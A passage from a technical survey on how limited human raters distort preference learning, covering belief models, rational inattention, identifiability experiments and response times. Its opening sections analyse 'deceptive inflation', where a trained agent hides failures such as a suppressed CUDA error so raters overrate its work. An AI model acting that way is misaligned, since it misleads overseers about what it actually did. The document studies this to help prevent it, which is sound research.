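In another example, an agent can install the CUDA package with or without a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation succeeds, both versions produce the same log, so the rater's choices determine only a weighted average of the two versions' values. The developer could fit all the data by inferring an extremely high value for success with suppression and a low one for success without it. The agent might then learn to suppress errors even though the rater model is exactly right. Lang and colleagues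 also construct a case in which some values that fit the data lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does.

### Two ways to look better than you are

Lang and colleagues predict two failures if the developer ignores the rater's limited view. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better by making the rater overestimate its work more than the best behaviour would. In overjustification, the agent makes the rater underestimate its work less than the best behaviour would, but does worse work as a result.

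The CUDA example shows deceptive inflation. Installing some drivers first is worth 1. Trying to install CUDA then adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails, or 6 if the agent hides the failure. If it succeeds half the time, an honest attempt is worth 3.5 on average, and an attempt that hides any failure is worth 3. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent skipped the installation and that it hid a failure. The attempt that hides failures therefore appears to be worth 4.5 on average, so ordinary training favors it. Training would favor the honest attempt only if the rater, seeing no mention of CUDA, thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

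Too much suspicion can also do harm. In the NumPy example, success adds 5 and failure subtracts 1. The agent can prove that it succeeded by printing a long log, which the rater dislikes, say by 1 point. If the chance of success is again 50%, a quiet attempt is worth 2 on average and a wordy one 1.5. A rater who believes that silence means success only 10% of the time undervalues the quiet attempt, so training selects the wordy one, which is called overjustification. If the rater is instead 90% confident that silence means success, training selects skipping the installation, because doing nothing appears to be worth 4.5.

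Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever training picks behaviour that looks best but isn't, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best. They assume that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The proof starts from a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the chosen behaviour looks better to raters than the best behaviour but is actually worse, then raters either overestimate it more than they overestimate the best behaviour (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification).

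Lang and colleagues tested the remedy in four versions of these examples, using simulated raters with known beliefs. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training with the belief matrix found it in three of the four, though they attributed one of those successes to luck because their theory predicted some remaining ambiguity.

Real raters' beliefs are harder to know. Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the belief matrix cause at most proportional errors in the values, provided no ambiguity remains. But the multiplier can be large. In the empty-log example, changing the belief in success from 90% to 91% moves the value of a hidden error from −4 to about −4.6. At 50%, a change of one percentage point moves it by only 0.02. Lang and colleagues also acknowledge that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex task, and suggest modelling their beliefs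 about the features that matter to them.

### A model that is broad enough

Lang and Forré (2025) take up that suggestion in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In their theory, a rater gives each feature of an answer a value, such as −10 for a security vulnerability in code, and adds up the values of the features they believe are present. The developer has to know which features the rater believes are present and which ones really are.

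Suppose a rater scores two pieces of code. Both work, and both have a vulnerability, but the rater notices it only in the first.

| Code | What the rater believes | What is true | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Works, has a vulnerability | Works, has a vulnerability | −8 |
| Second | Works | Works, has a vulnerability | 2 |

The only difference the rater can see between the two pieces of code is the vulnerability, so its value must be −10. The developer can then correct the second score from 2 to −8. Without the first piece of code, the scores would contain no information about how much the rater minds vulnerabilities, and even a model that rewards vulnerabilities would fit them.

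Lang and Forré call a rater model complete if it leaves no ambiguity about the true values. It is enough that the true features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the features the rater believes are present in the outputs they judged. In practice, the rater doesn't have to notice every flaw, but must sometimes notice each kind. This is a much weaker requirement than reading every answer carefully. The condition still fails for the invented citations that Ann and Ben never question, unless someone can show them a few that they recognize as invented.

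Nobody has a complete list of the features a rater cares about. Lang and Forré therefore require only a model that covers the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of true values and rater scores that the true model allows. If a covering model is also complete, the developer can use it to recover the true values without learning the true model.

However, a broader model needs more varied data, so a model can be too broad as well as too narrow. Suppose a rater dislikes wrong doses of a medicine, whether too high or too low, but notices only the ones that are too high. A model with the single feature "wrong dose" gives both errors the same value, so the rater's feedback on high doses also shows how bad low ones are. A model with separate features for high and low doses can represent everything the first can, but the feedback doesn't determine the value of a low dose.

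Lang and Forré propose building a covering model from a foundation model, a large AI system trained on broad data. The features would be the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. The developer would use two versions of the model, one representing what the rater believes and the other what really happened. The developer would learn a value for each feature from the rater's scores and the first version's activations, then apply those values to the second version's activations. The two versions resemble the human simulator and the direct translator that Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe, except that here the developer wants both.

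The first version has to miss the same things as the rater. If the rater's only disadvantage is missing information, the developer can show the model the same limited log. In the empty-log example, the model might then represent some chance of a hidden error, and the rater's score would help set a value for that error. The second version would apply that value in full when it reads the complete record of a failed installation.

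If the rater sees everything but doesn't understand it, the model needs the rater's blind spots too. Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model told to imitate a person may still represent the truth internally, as some experiments on detecting lies in AI systems suggest. An earlier version may also have different blind spots from a human's.

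The proposal also requires simple weighted sums to translate the model's activations into the rater's concepts. There is some reason to hope they can, because interpretability research has found many human concepts represented this way. But the sums must correctly translate the rater's mistaken beliefs as well as the truth, which is a much stronger requirement. Lang and Forré did not test the proposal in their paper.

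### Raters who decide how closely to look

The belief matrix describes what raters conclude from what they see. Rational inattention, the economic theory behind the comparison model, also tries to explain how much they look at. Xing sets out its standard form. A rater starts with a belief about which answer is better and decides how much to find out before choosing. The rater maximizes

expected payoff − κ × information gathered

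where κ is the cost of a unit of information. If the rater sometimes chooses each answer, the solution for a given state of the evidence is

log odds = α + Δ/κ

Attention β is therefore 1/κ. The default α is the log odds of how often the rater chooses each answer across all possible states of the evidence.

For example, suppose the better-written answer is also the better one in 80% of pairs, the difference in quality is always 2, and raters know both facts. Solving the rater's problem shows what happens in the other 20% of pairs, where the better-written answer is worse.

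| Cost of information κ | Attention β | Default towards the better-written answer | Chance of wrongly choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.46 | 7% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.13 | 53% |
| Above 1.44 | Rater doesn't look | Always chooses it | 100% |

The theory predicts that when checking takes more effort, raters pay less attention and rely more on their default. In this example, doubling the effort turns a mostly reliable rater into one who picks the worse answer slightly more often than not. Above a certain level of effort, checking isn't worthwhile, and the rater judges by the writing alone. A rater who trusts polished writing too much would stop checking at an even lower level.

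This link between attention and defaults rules out many of the combinations that the comparison model allows. But it doesn't separate quality from attention, because the solution depends only on Δ/κ, the ratio of the difference in quality to the effort of finding it. If both double, raters make the same choices. A developer would still have to measure the effort in some other way, perhaps with a model of decision time.

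Real raters may not fit the theory either. It assumes that they weigh effort against benefit optimally and can learn anything if they try hard enough, but some raters lack the knowledge to find a flaw with any reasonable amount of effort.

### When the rater model is wrong

Every rater model will be somewhat wrong. Much of the research on the effects of such errors is about people who demonstrate a task rather than compare answers, but in both cases the learner must infer values from behaviour.

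*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with known values and biases such as short-sightedness or optimism, then had a learner infer the values from their behaviour. A learner that assumed a biased person was rational apart from random noise sometimes did worse than one that kept its starting guess. Assuming the right type of bias could work better than assuming noisy rationality, even when the learner got the bias's strength somewhat wrong.

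Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the learner knows the bias. A rational driver might stay in lane whether or not they care about speed, while a short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake. Similarly, a rater who sometimes chooses the worse of two answers reveals something about how much the answers differ in quality, which the learner couldn't infer if the rater always chose the better one.

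Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging one applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any dataset and any assumed model of the person, there is a true model very close to the assumed one for which the squared error in the inferred values is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, so Hong and colleagues think the case is unlikely to arise in practice.

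The encouraging theorem requires both the true and the assumed model to be strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means that the data always favour one set of values clearly over the alternatives, and that raising the value of an option someone already prefers can't make them stop preferring it. The average squared error in the values is then at most

(2/c) × (average difference between the two models)

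The difference is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant c measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens away from the best-fitting values. A better rater model then gives a smaller bound on the error.

In the comparison model, c can't be larger than β²/4, so the guarantee is much weaker when attention β is low. The multiplier 2/c is at least 8 at β = 1 and at least 3,200 at β = 0.05. Suppose the developer overlooks a default of 0.1, which shifts an even vote to only 52.5%. The resulting error in Δ is 0.1/β. This is a harmless 0.1 at full attention (β = 1), but at β = 0.05 it is 2, as large as the real difference in the medicine example. A rater model that predicts votes almost perfectly can therefore be badly wrong about quality where flaws are hardest to see.

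Hong and colleagues found in simulations that small errors in the model usually caused only small errors in the values. They got the same result using a bias estimated from real people's demonstrations. These results are reassuring for that kind of task, but they don't cover comparisons in which most raters miss the difference.

Getting the rater's options wrong can do even more damage. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't properly assess the cheaper of two packages. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, by their true values, of the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot learns nearly the opposite of what they want. The paper also finds that some mistakes of this kind do much less harm than others, so a developer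 who is unsure could deliberately err in the safer direction.

### Learning the rater model from data

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's goals and their biases, so any method that learns a rater model needs some other information. Hong and colleagues describe several attempts. Reddy and colleagues learned people's mistaken beliefs about how a system responds to their actions, which made the inferred values more accurate. They had already decided what kind of mistake to look for, which helped. Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases of any kind from demonstrations of many similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

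For preference data, the extra information could come from experts who establish the quality of a sample of answers. The developer could then train a model to predict how raters judge answers of known quality. This model could capture far more than two error rates, such as whether raters miss more errors in long tables or trust confident wording too much. But like any expert check, it would miss blind spots that raters and experts share.

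## What if something changes attention but not quality?

A rater model needs information that judgments alone don't contain. A developer can produce some of this information by randomly assigning raters to judge the same answers under different conditions, such as two minutes or ten minutes per answer. Because the answers are the same, so is their quality. If the time limit affects judgments only through attention, any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from attention. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction because it excludes every other way the condition could affect judgments.

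### More time, more flags

Suppose raters flag 18% of the answers in two minutes and 27% in ten, with no false alarms. Then

0.18 = flaw rate × noticing rate in two minutes

0.27 = flaw rate × noticing rate in ten minutes

Dividing the second line by the first cancels the flaw rate and shows that the extra time raised the noticing rate by 50%. The exact flaw rate is still unknown, but it must be at least 27%, so raters with two minutes notice at most two thirds of the flawed answers.

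| Flaw rate | Noticing rate in two minutes | Noticing rate in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 67% | 100% |
| 30% | 60% | 90% |
| 54% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% | 18% | 27% |

To choose a row, the developer needs one condition in which raters notice everything. Giving raters more time until the flag rate stops rising doesn't guarantee this. If the rate levels off at 30%, raters have found either every flaw or only the flaws they can recognize. For example, more time doesn't help a rater who has no idea that a citation is invented.

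False alarms would weaken even the minimum. Suppose 20% of answers have a flaw and raters notice 90% of those flaws under either time limit. If raters with ten minutes also object to one sound answer in nine, the flag rates are again 18% and 27%.

The same experiment tells the developer more when raters compare two answers. Suppose a polished answer with a wrong dose gets 70% of the votes in two minutes and 60% in ten. The majority is wrong both times. But if more time raises attention (β) and leaves the default (η) alone, the change in log odds is

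(β in ten minutes − β in two minutes) × Δ

The first factor is positive, so the answer that gains votes must be the better one. The developer does not need to know the default to learn this. Without the experiment, votes alone could not rule out any ranking.

But the default may also change, because rationally inattentive raters rely on it less when checking gets easier. In the earlier example of raters who trust good writing, halving the cost of information raised β by 1 and cut the default by 0.67, so the log odds of choosing the better-written answer change by Δ − 0.67. Votes still shift toward the better answer when the two differ by 2 in either direction. But if the better-written answer is better by only 0.5, it loses votes and looks worse. If the default falls by the same amount in every pair, the developer can cancel out the fall by comparing the changes between pairs.

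### Clicks on search results

Web search is the closest case that researchers have solved. A search company wants to know how relevant each result is, but people click more on results near the top of the page because they are more likely to see them. The usual model, called the examination hypothesis, is

click rate = relevance × chance of being seen

This is the flaw model with different names. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which clicks determine relevance up to an unknown common multiplier.

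Viewing conditions, such as positions on the page, form a network in which two conditions are linked if at least one item has appeared in both. Relevance is identifiable up to scale if and only if this network is connected, meaning that a path of links joins any two conditions.

The network works the same way for raters. Here the items are types of answer and the conditions are ways of reading them.

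| Type of answer | Flags in two minutes | Flags in ten minutes | Flags with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 12% | 18% | – |
| Calculations | – | 27% | 36% |
| Summaries | – | – | 12% |

The conditions are linked because raters read timelines under both of the first two and calculations under both of the last two. When given ten minutes, raters flag calculations 1.5 times as often as timelines. When given a checklist, they flag summaries a third as often as calculations. The flaw rates of timelines, calculations and summaries are therefore in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1, although raters never read timelines and summaries under the same condition.

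To prove the theorem, suppose two explanations both fit the clicks. The first gives item x a relevance r(x) and condition t a chance of being seen o(t), and the second gives them r′(x) and o′(t). Assume that none of these is zero. Wherever item x appeared in condition t,

r(x) × o(t) = r′(x) × o′(t), so r(x) / r′(x) = o′(t) / o(t)

The left side of the last equation depends only on the item, and the right side depends only on the condition. The right side must therefore be the same for any two conditions that share an item, and so for any two conditions joined by a chain of links. In a connected network, such a chain joins every pair of conditions, so r(x) / r′(x) is the same number for every item, and the two explanations differ only in scale.

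For the other direction, suppose the network falls into two parts with no link between them. No item has appeared in both parts. Multiply the relevance of every item in the first part by 1.2, divide the chance of being seen there by 1.2, and leave the second part alone. Every click rate stays the same, but the items in the first part now look 20% more relevant than before compared with those in the second. (The factor has to be small enough to keep every rate at or below 100%.)

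The proof assumes that the developer knows the click rates exactly. Chen and colleagues also calculate how noisy a link is, and links based on rare events are noisier. If raters judge 1,000 answers in each condition and flag 18% without extra time and 27% with it, the noticing rate rose by a factor of between about 1.3 and 1.8, with 95% confidence. If they flag 2% and 3%, the range is 0.9 to 2.6, so the developer can't be sure that extra time raised the noticing rate at all.

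In a simulation with two unconnected groups of positions, a standard method predicted clicks almost perfectly, but its relevance estimates had a correlation of only 0.71 with true relevance. Moving a single document from one group to the other connected the groups and raised the correlation to 1.00. In general, connecting K groups takes only K − 1 such moves. A second remedy, which needs no new data, is to assume that two similar conditions, such as neighbouring positions, get the same attention. This gave a correlation of 0.98, and the error grows with the true difference in attention between the two conditions.

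Real data can be badly fragmented. In TianGong-ST, a large set of search logs, counting each combination of position and result type separately gives 20,704 viewing conditions, which form 2,900 unconnected pieces. Describing what affects attention in more detail makes the model more realistic but leaves fewer items to link the conditions.

### If the old ranking was already good

Search companies have noticed that the better their existing ranking is, the worse the new models they train on its clicks are. One explanation is confounding. A good ranking puts relevant results at the top, so a high click rate there could be due to either relevance or position.

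Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show that this explanation is incomplete. They study models that add a position effect and a relevance score to get the log odds of a click. In the terms of the comparison model, position acts as a default. If such a model describes users correctly and the network is connected, the old ranking doesn't bias the estimates, because the model can match every click rate exactly, however often each one appears in the data.

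If the model is wrong, it can't match every click rate, and the old ranking determines which errors count most. The model can be wrong because the old ranking used information it lacks. A developer could create the same problem by using user complaints to send suspicious answers to slower, more careful raters. Suppose 20% of the answers in the quick queue and 30% in the slow queue have a flaw, and raters notice 90% of the flaws in both. They flag 18% and 27% of the answers, the same rates as in the experiment with time limits, even though attention is the same in both queues. Assigning answers to the queues at random would prevent this.

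Hager and colleagues also propose a partial fix that gives more weight to items in positions where they rarely appeared. In their simulations, this reduced the old ranking's influence as long as that ranking had some randomness, but it did not remove the error from using the wrong model.

They also prove that exact repeats aren't always necessary. Similar documents in different positions can link those positions if relevance changes smoothly with the documents' features. This brings back the smoothness assumption, which gets harder to satisfy as the number of features grows, because fewer documents are then close to one another.

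### Attention that depends on the answer

The click theorem assumes that the chance of being seen depends on the condition and not on the item. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument when it is applied to raters. Suppose raters flag 18% of type X answers and 6% of type Y answers when they have two minutes, and 27% and 9% when they have ten.

| Explanation | Flaw rate of X | Flaw rate of Y | Noticing rate for X | Noticing rate for Y |
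|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y has a third as many flaws | 30% | 10% | 60%, then 90% | 60%, then 90% |
| Y has as many flaws, but they are three times harder to see | 30% | 30% | 60%, then 90% | 20%, then 30% |
| Y has twice as many flaws, and they are six times harder to see | 30% | 60% | 60%, then 90% | 10%, then 15% |

Both types appear in both conditions, so the network is connected. Flags on both types rise by half, as the model predicts. A developer who applies the theorem will conclude that Y has a third of the flaws, but the method actually recovers each type's flaw rate multiplied by how visible its flaws are.

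Letting attention depend on the type of answer as well as the time limit doesn't solve this. "Type X in two minutes" and "type Y in two minutes" are then different conditions. No answer belongs to both types, so the network splits in two and, by the theorem, we can no longer compare X with Y.

The data can sometimes show that the assumption is false. If the flags on Y had risen from 6% to 18% while those on X rose from 18% to 27%, no single effect of time could explain both increases. But equal increases don't show that the flaws are equally visible. The experiment by Park and colleagues, in which people noticed far more contradictions than missing steps, is a good reason to doubt that they are.

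The exclusion restriction is still useful for comparing versions of the same kind of answer. If two AI systems both write calculations with the same mix of errors, their errors are probably about equally visible, so the effect of visibility cancels out. The restriction is much less safe for comparing calculations with literature reviews, or a system that makes blatant mistakes with one that makes subtle ones.

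### Shoppers who don't look at every option

Economists have a related problem. Someone who doesn't buy a product may dislike it or may never have considered it. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2019), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, study households choosing how much insurance to buy. In their simplest case, everyone considers the policy with more coverage, but only some people consider the cheaper one with less:

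share choosing the cheaper policy = share who consider it × share who would prefer it

They reverse the time-limit experiment by using a change in prices, which they assume affects what people prefer but not what they consider. As insurance gets more expensive, more people prefer less coverage. Once prices are high enough that everyone does, the share choosing the cheaper policy equals the share who consider it. If 80% choose it at that point, the other 20% did not consider it. If prices never get that high and the largest share observed is 60%, the share who consider it could be anything from 60% to 100%.

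A developer could try this by varying how serious a planted error is, but serious errors are often easier to see. A misplaced decimal point might be about equally visible in the dose of a harmless vitamin and the dose of a heart drug, yet matter far more for the heart drug. If the heart drug error is so dangerous that everyone who notices it rejects the answer, and there are no false alarms, the rejection rate for that kind of error equals the rate at which raters notice it.

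Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, shows that data from a limited range of prices, however wide, can only give bounds on the share of people who consider an option, not its exact value. Until the price is high or low enough to tell them apart, someone who intensely dislikes the option behaves just like someone who never considers it.

Allen also asks how much people would gain if something made them consider an option they had overlooked. Without further assumptions, the gain could be anything from zero to infinity, because the choices of people who overlooked the option contain no information about how much they would have liked it. Similarly, a time-limit experiment can show that raters miss many flaws without showing how bad those flaws are.

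Preferences and attention may also be linked. Barseghyan and colleagues write that identification "breaks down completely" if what people consider can depend on their preferences without restriction. They can allow some kinds of dependence, and more when each option's price varies separately. In their data, households that don't mind risk considered each of the safer policies 15% less often than extremely risk-averse households did. Similarly, raters who care most about accuracy may check facts most carefully. A developer who counted only the raters who noticed an error would then overestimate how much the others would mind it.

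So much depends on these assumptions that it is easy to adopt one just because it gives an answer. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) quotes a 1950 warning against this by the economists Koopmans and Reiersøl.

### Learning when only some flaws have labels

A medical record lists the diseases doctors have diagnosed, but a missing diagnosis doesn't mean the patient is healthy. Machine-learning researchers call learning from this kind of data positive-unlabelled learning, because some positive cases are labelled and all other cases are unlabelled. Flags are data of this kind if there are no false alarms. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, define the label frequency as the fraction of all cases that are labelled divided by the fraction that are positive. For flags, this is the noticing rate.

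The most common assumption in this field is that every positive case, here a flawed answer, has the same chance of being flagged. A model that predicts flags then ranks answers correctly by their chance of being flawed, even if we don't know how often raters notice flaws. A weaker version lets the chance of a flag rise with how clearly flawed an answer is, and the ranking is still correct. Neither version fits an answer with an invented citation, which is certainly flawed but rarely flagged.

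In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) let the labelling rate vary with a case's features. If it could vary with all of them, a missing label could always mean either that the case is sound or that a positive case went unnoticed. So they require the labelling rate to depend on fewer features than the true class does. For instance, whether raters notice a flaw might depend only on an answer's length, while the flaw rate depends on both length and topic. Among answers of the same length, raters then notice flaws at the same rate across topics, so topics flagged more often have more flaws.

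This is also an exclusion restriction, since it assumes that topic doesn't affect attention. It still leaves the level of the noticing rate unknown, so Bekker and colleagues need a further assumption, such as a recognizable group of cases that are all positive (here, all flawed). If every 500-word answer about a fictitious drug is flawed and raters flag 60% of them, the noticing rate at that length is 60%. But that rate applies to other topics only if noticing doesn't depend on topic.

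*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a test of whether the labelling rate is constant. The test needs the share of positive cases, which for raters is the unknown flaw rate. It then treats the unlabelled cases that look most like the labelled ones as positive. Invented citations that nobody flags don't look like anything raters have flagged, so the test would probably not count them as positive.

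### Random answers and random attention

Preference data have a second problem of cause and effect, which concerns who judges which answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat a prompt with two answers as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. They list three assumptions under which the data show how raters would judge any pair of answers:

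- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one that this rater makes when shown this pair.
- Unconfoundedness: which pairs a rater sees has nothing to do with what that rater would choose.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Ordinary data collection often violates the second assumption, because users judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. For example, medical experts ask about specialized topics, get technical answers and like them. A reward model may then learn that people in general like technical answers, when only experts do.

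The third assumption can't hold for whole texts, since nobody can collect every possible answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a requirement that every combination of the relevant features appears. They tested the effect of correlation between two features, truthfulness and following instructions. As the correlation in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, the reward model's accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on similar data, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on data where the two features conflicted. In UltraFeedback, the preference dataset they used, the correlation is 0.63.

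In another test, raters who cared about helpfulness judged only one kind of prompt, and raters who cared about harmlessness judged only another kind. Reward models trained on these data were right less than 55% of the time when the researchers swapped the prompts. Mixing the prompts between the groups improved the results.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would show only how answers affect votes. If few raters notice a misplaced decimal point, the vote will be close to even, and assigning the answers at random will only give an unbiased estimate of that vote. To learn about attention, the developer must also randomize how raters look at the answers.

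### Order and time

The order of the answers is easy to randomize. Suppose 60% of raters choose answer A when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The log odds of choosing A are then 0.41 and −0.20. If order adds the same amount in favour of whichever answer comes first, the average of the two, 0.10, is the log odds without the effect of order. Half their difference, 0.30, is the default towards the first answer. Averaging removes this one default but leaves β and Δ multiplied together, so it doesn't separate attention from quality.

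Order might also affect attention, for example if raters read the second answer less carefully. Then a flaw in A loses it more votes when A comes first, and the simple average no longer isolates the default. Search has a similar complication. As Hager and colleagues note, people trust a search engine to put the best results first, so position can affect what they believe about a result as well as whether they see it. Chen and colleagues exclude this effect, known as trust bias, from their theorem.

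Time limits are closer to what the exclusion restriction requires, because they don't tell raters what to value. The best evidence that preferences can stay fixed while attention changes comes from outside AI. *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) reports an online experiment with 2,135 people and 12,297 choices. The experiment kept the options the same but varied the mental effort needed to understand them across three levels. People could also take a default option that was worse than the others but required no effort.

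A model with stable preferences and varying attention fitted the data at all three levels of difficulty. If everyone had considered every option, the choices would have implied that preferences changed with the difficulty, which makes little sense when the options were the same. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that incomplete attention may have led 24% of people to a worse choice at the highest difficulty, 17% at the middle and 4% at the lowest.

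This supports the exclusion restriction, but in an easy setting. The participants chose for themselves, with money at stake, among options whose payoffs they could work out. Also, a statistical test that fails to detect a change in preferences doesn't prove there was none.

Raters of AI answers may have less settled preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from those that people construct on the spot from whatever features stand out, which change with the context. A rater who bases a preference on tone and layout after two minutes might base it on the argument after ten, so the extra time would change the preference itself. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change a rater's state during the task and so distort the labels. For example, a tight deadline could make raters irritable and harsh as well as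 inattentive.

### Does a critique change the standard?

A critique from a person or an AI system can direct raters' attention far more precisely than extra time can. For the answers about a medicine, it might read, "Compare the dose in the second answer with the usual range." Suppose the correct answer's share of the vote rises from 52% to 73% (0.08 to 1.0 in log odds) when raters see this comment. At least three things could explain the increase.

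| What the critique changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: raters now notice the error | Δ = 2, β = 0.04, η = 0 | Δ = 2, β = 0.5, η = 0 |
| Default: raters defer to the critic | Δ = 2, β = 0.04, η = 0 | Δ = 2, β = 0.04, η = 0.92 |
| Standard: raters now think such errors matter more | Δ = 0.16, β = 0.5, η = 0 | Δ = 2, β = 0.5, η = 0 |

The exclusion restriction allows only the first effect. The third could still be an improvement if the critique reminds raters of the standard they were supposed to apply, but the critique could equally lead them away from that standard. For example, a critic that complains about tone in every comment may teach raters to care about tone.

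Economists face the same doubt about advertising. Aguiar and colleagues mention earlier studies that assumed advertisements affect which products people consider but not which they prefer. That is hard to believe of most advertisements. It is also hard to believe of a critique that argues for a verdict, since it too tries to persuade people as well as draw their attention.

Some evidence suggests that raters are easy to sway. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. People who accept the opposite of their own choice might also accept a critic's choice. In the study by Dong and colleagues, for example, the experts failed to reject most of the misleading AI scores.

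A developer can measure how much of a critique's effect comes from raters deferring to it by including some critiques that are wrong. Suppose raters flag 18% of answers without critiques and 27% with them, and flag 5% of sound answers after reading a false complaint. If every sound answer in the main experiment came with a similar complaint, the estimated minimum flaw rate would fall from 27% to about 23%. The false complaints have to be as convincing as the critic's real mistakes, or the correction will be too small.

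The wording of critiques can also make the exclusion restriction more plausible. A critique that points to a passage, or places the standard dose next to it, gives raters something to check and lets them judge the answer themselves. To help detect whether critiques changed the raters' standard, researchers could ask the same raters afterwards how serious a wrong dose is and compare their replies with those of raters who saw no critique.

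## What do response times and reading records add?

Time limits and critiques change how raters work. A developer can also let raters work as usual and record how long they take and which parts of the answers they look at. These records might help distinguish answers that are close in quality from answers that differ in a way raters missed.

### How evidence builds up

The drift-diffusion model is psychologists' most widely used account of how people make a choice and how long it takes them. While a rater compares answers A and B, evidence builds up as a running total that starts at zero. Each moment adds a steady amount v, called the drift, plus some random noise. The rater chooses A if the total reaches a boundary b, and B if it reaches −b. A positive drift favours A, and a careful rater has a high boundary. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response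 Time*, give the two formulas that matter here:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

mean decision time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is close to x when x is small. With no drift, the mean time is b².

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with log odds of 2bv, so the votes determine only the product of b and v. The second formula implies that the lead in votes (A's share minus B's) divided by the mean time equals v/b. The product and this ratio together determine both b and v.

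Suppose A gets 55% of the votes, so that bv is 0.1. If the mean time is about 1.0, then v/b is 0.10/1.0, which gives v = 0.1 and b = 1. If the votes are the same but the mean time is about 0.04, a twenty-fifth as long, then v/b is 2.5, which gives v = 0.5 and b = 0.2. In the first case, careful raters (b = 1) found the answers nearly equal (v = 0.1). In the second, the difference was five times as large, but hasty raters chose before much evidence had built up.

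If the drift equals the real difference in quality Δ, attention β in the comparison model equals 2b, and response times would separate attention from quality.

### When the evidence itself is weak

But β also depends on how much of the difference a rater can see. Let a be the share of the difference the rater sees, so the drift is v = aΔ. We can estimate v and b from response times, but we can't separate a from Δ.

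| Situation | Δ | a | b | Share choosing the better answer | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal answers, careful raters | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 55% | 1.0 |
| Clear difference, hasty raters | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.04 |
| Large difference, mostly hidden, careful raters | 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 55% | 1.0 |

The first and third rows match in both votes and times, and the distinction between them is the one that matters most for a misplaced decimal point. Response times can show that raters were in a hurry, but not that they looked carefully and still missed the error.

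The noise causes a similar ambiguity, because doubling the noise, the drift and the boundary together would leave every choice and every response time unchanged. The formulas assume that the size of the noise is always one.

Raters who miss a flaw can still choose quickly. Suppose the answer with the tenfold overdose is much better written, nobody notices the dose, and the writing alone produces a drift of 1.5 towards that answer. With b = 1, 95% of raters choose it, in a mean time of 0.6. A method that treats quick choices as strong preferences would then give the wrong answer an especially high score.

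### Judging two rotated bars

In the paper that introduced the cycle test, Xing also reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference between the bars was known for every choice, on a scale from −3 to 3.

One choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The better bar was equally likely to be on either side, so a choice of "left" was as likely when the difference was large as when it was small. Response times were more informative about size, with the mean falling from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when they differed most. But a single response time still carried only 0.035 bits about size, while identifying which of the four possible sizes was present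 could take up to two bits.

The same difference also affected some people's choices more than others'. Each step on the scale added 0.45 to the log odds for the least sensitive person and 2.70, six times as much, for the most sensitive. Xing treats this sensitivity as a direct measurement of β, whatever its cause.

The experimenters also tracked where people looked. For the same true difference, each extra second looking at one bar went with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step in quality. This resembles a default (η) in the comparison model. But Xing points out that people may also look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

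Xing concludes that a developer can use response times to tell a near-tie from a large difference that raters fail to make out. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that response times track the size of a difference people can see, because both bars were in plain view and judging them took no special knowledge. To test the stronger claim, researchers would need to include large differences that are hard to see. The drift-diffusion model predicts that people would be about as slow on those as on near-ties.

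Xing also cautions that this task tested perception, not preference. Choosing between two bars takes about two seconds, while a rater may spend minutes on two long answers. Most of that time goes into reading, and the total depends on the length and difficulty of the text as well as on how close the answers are.

### Learning preferences from times

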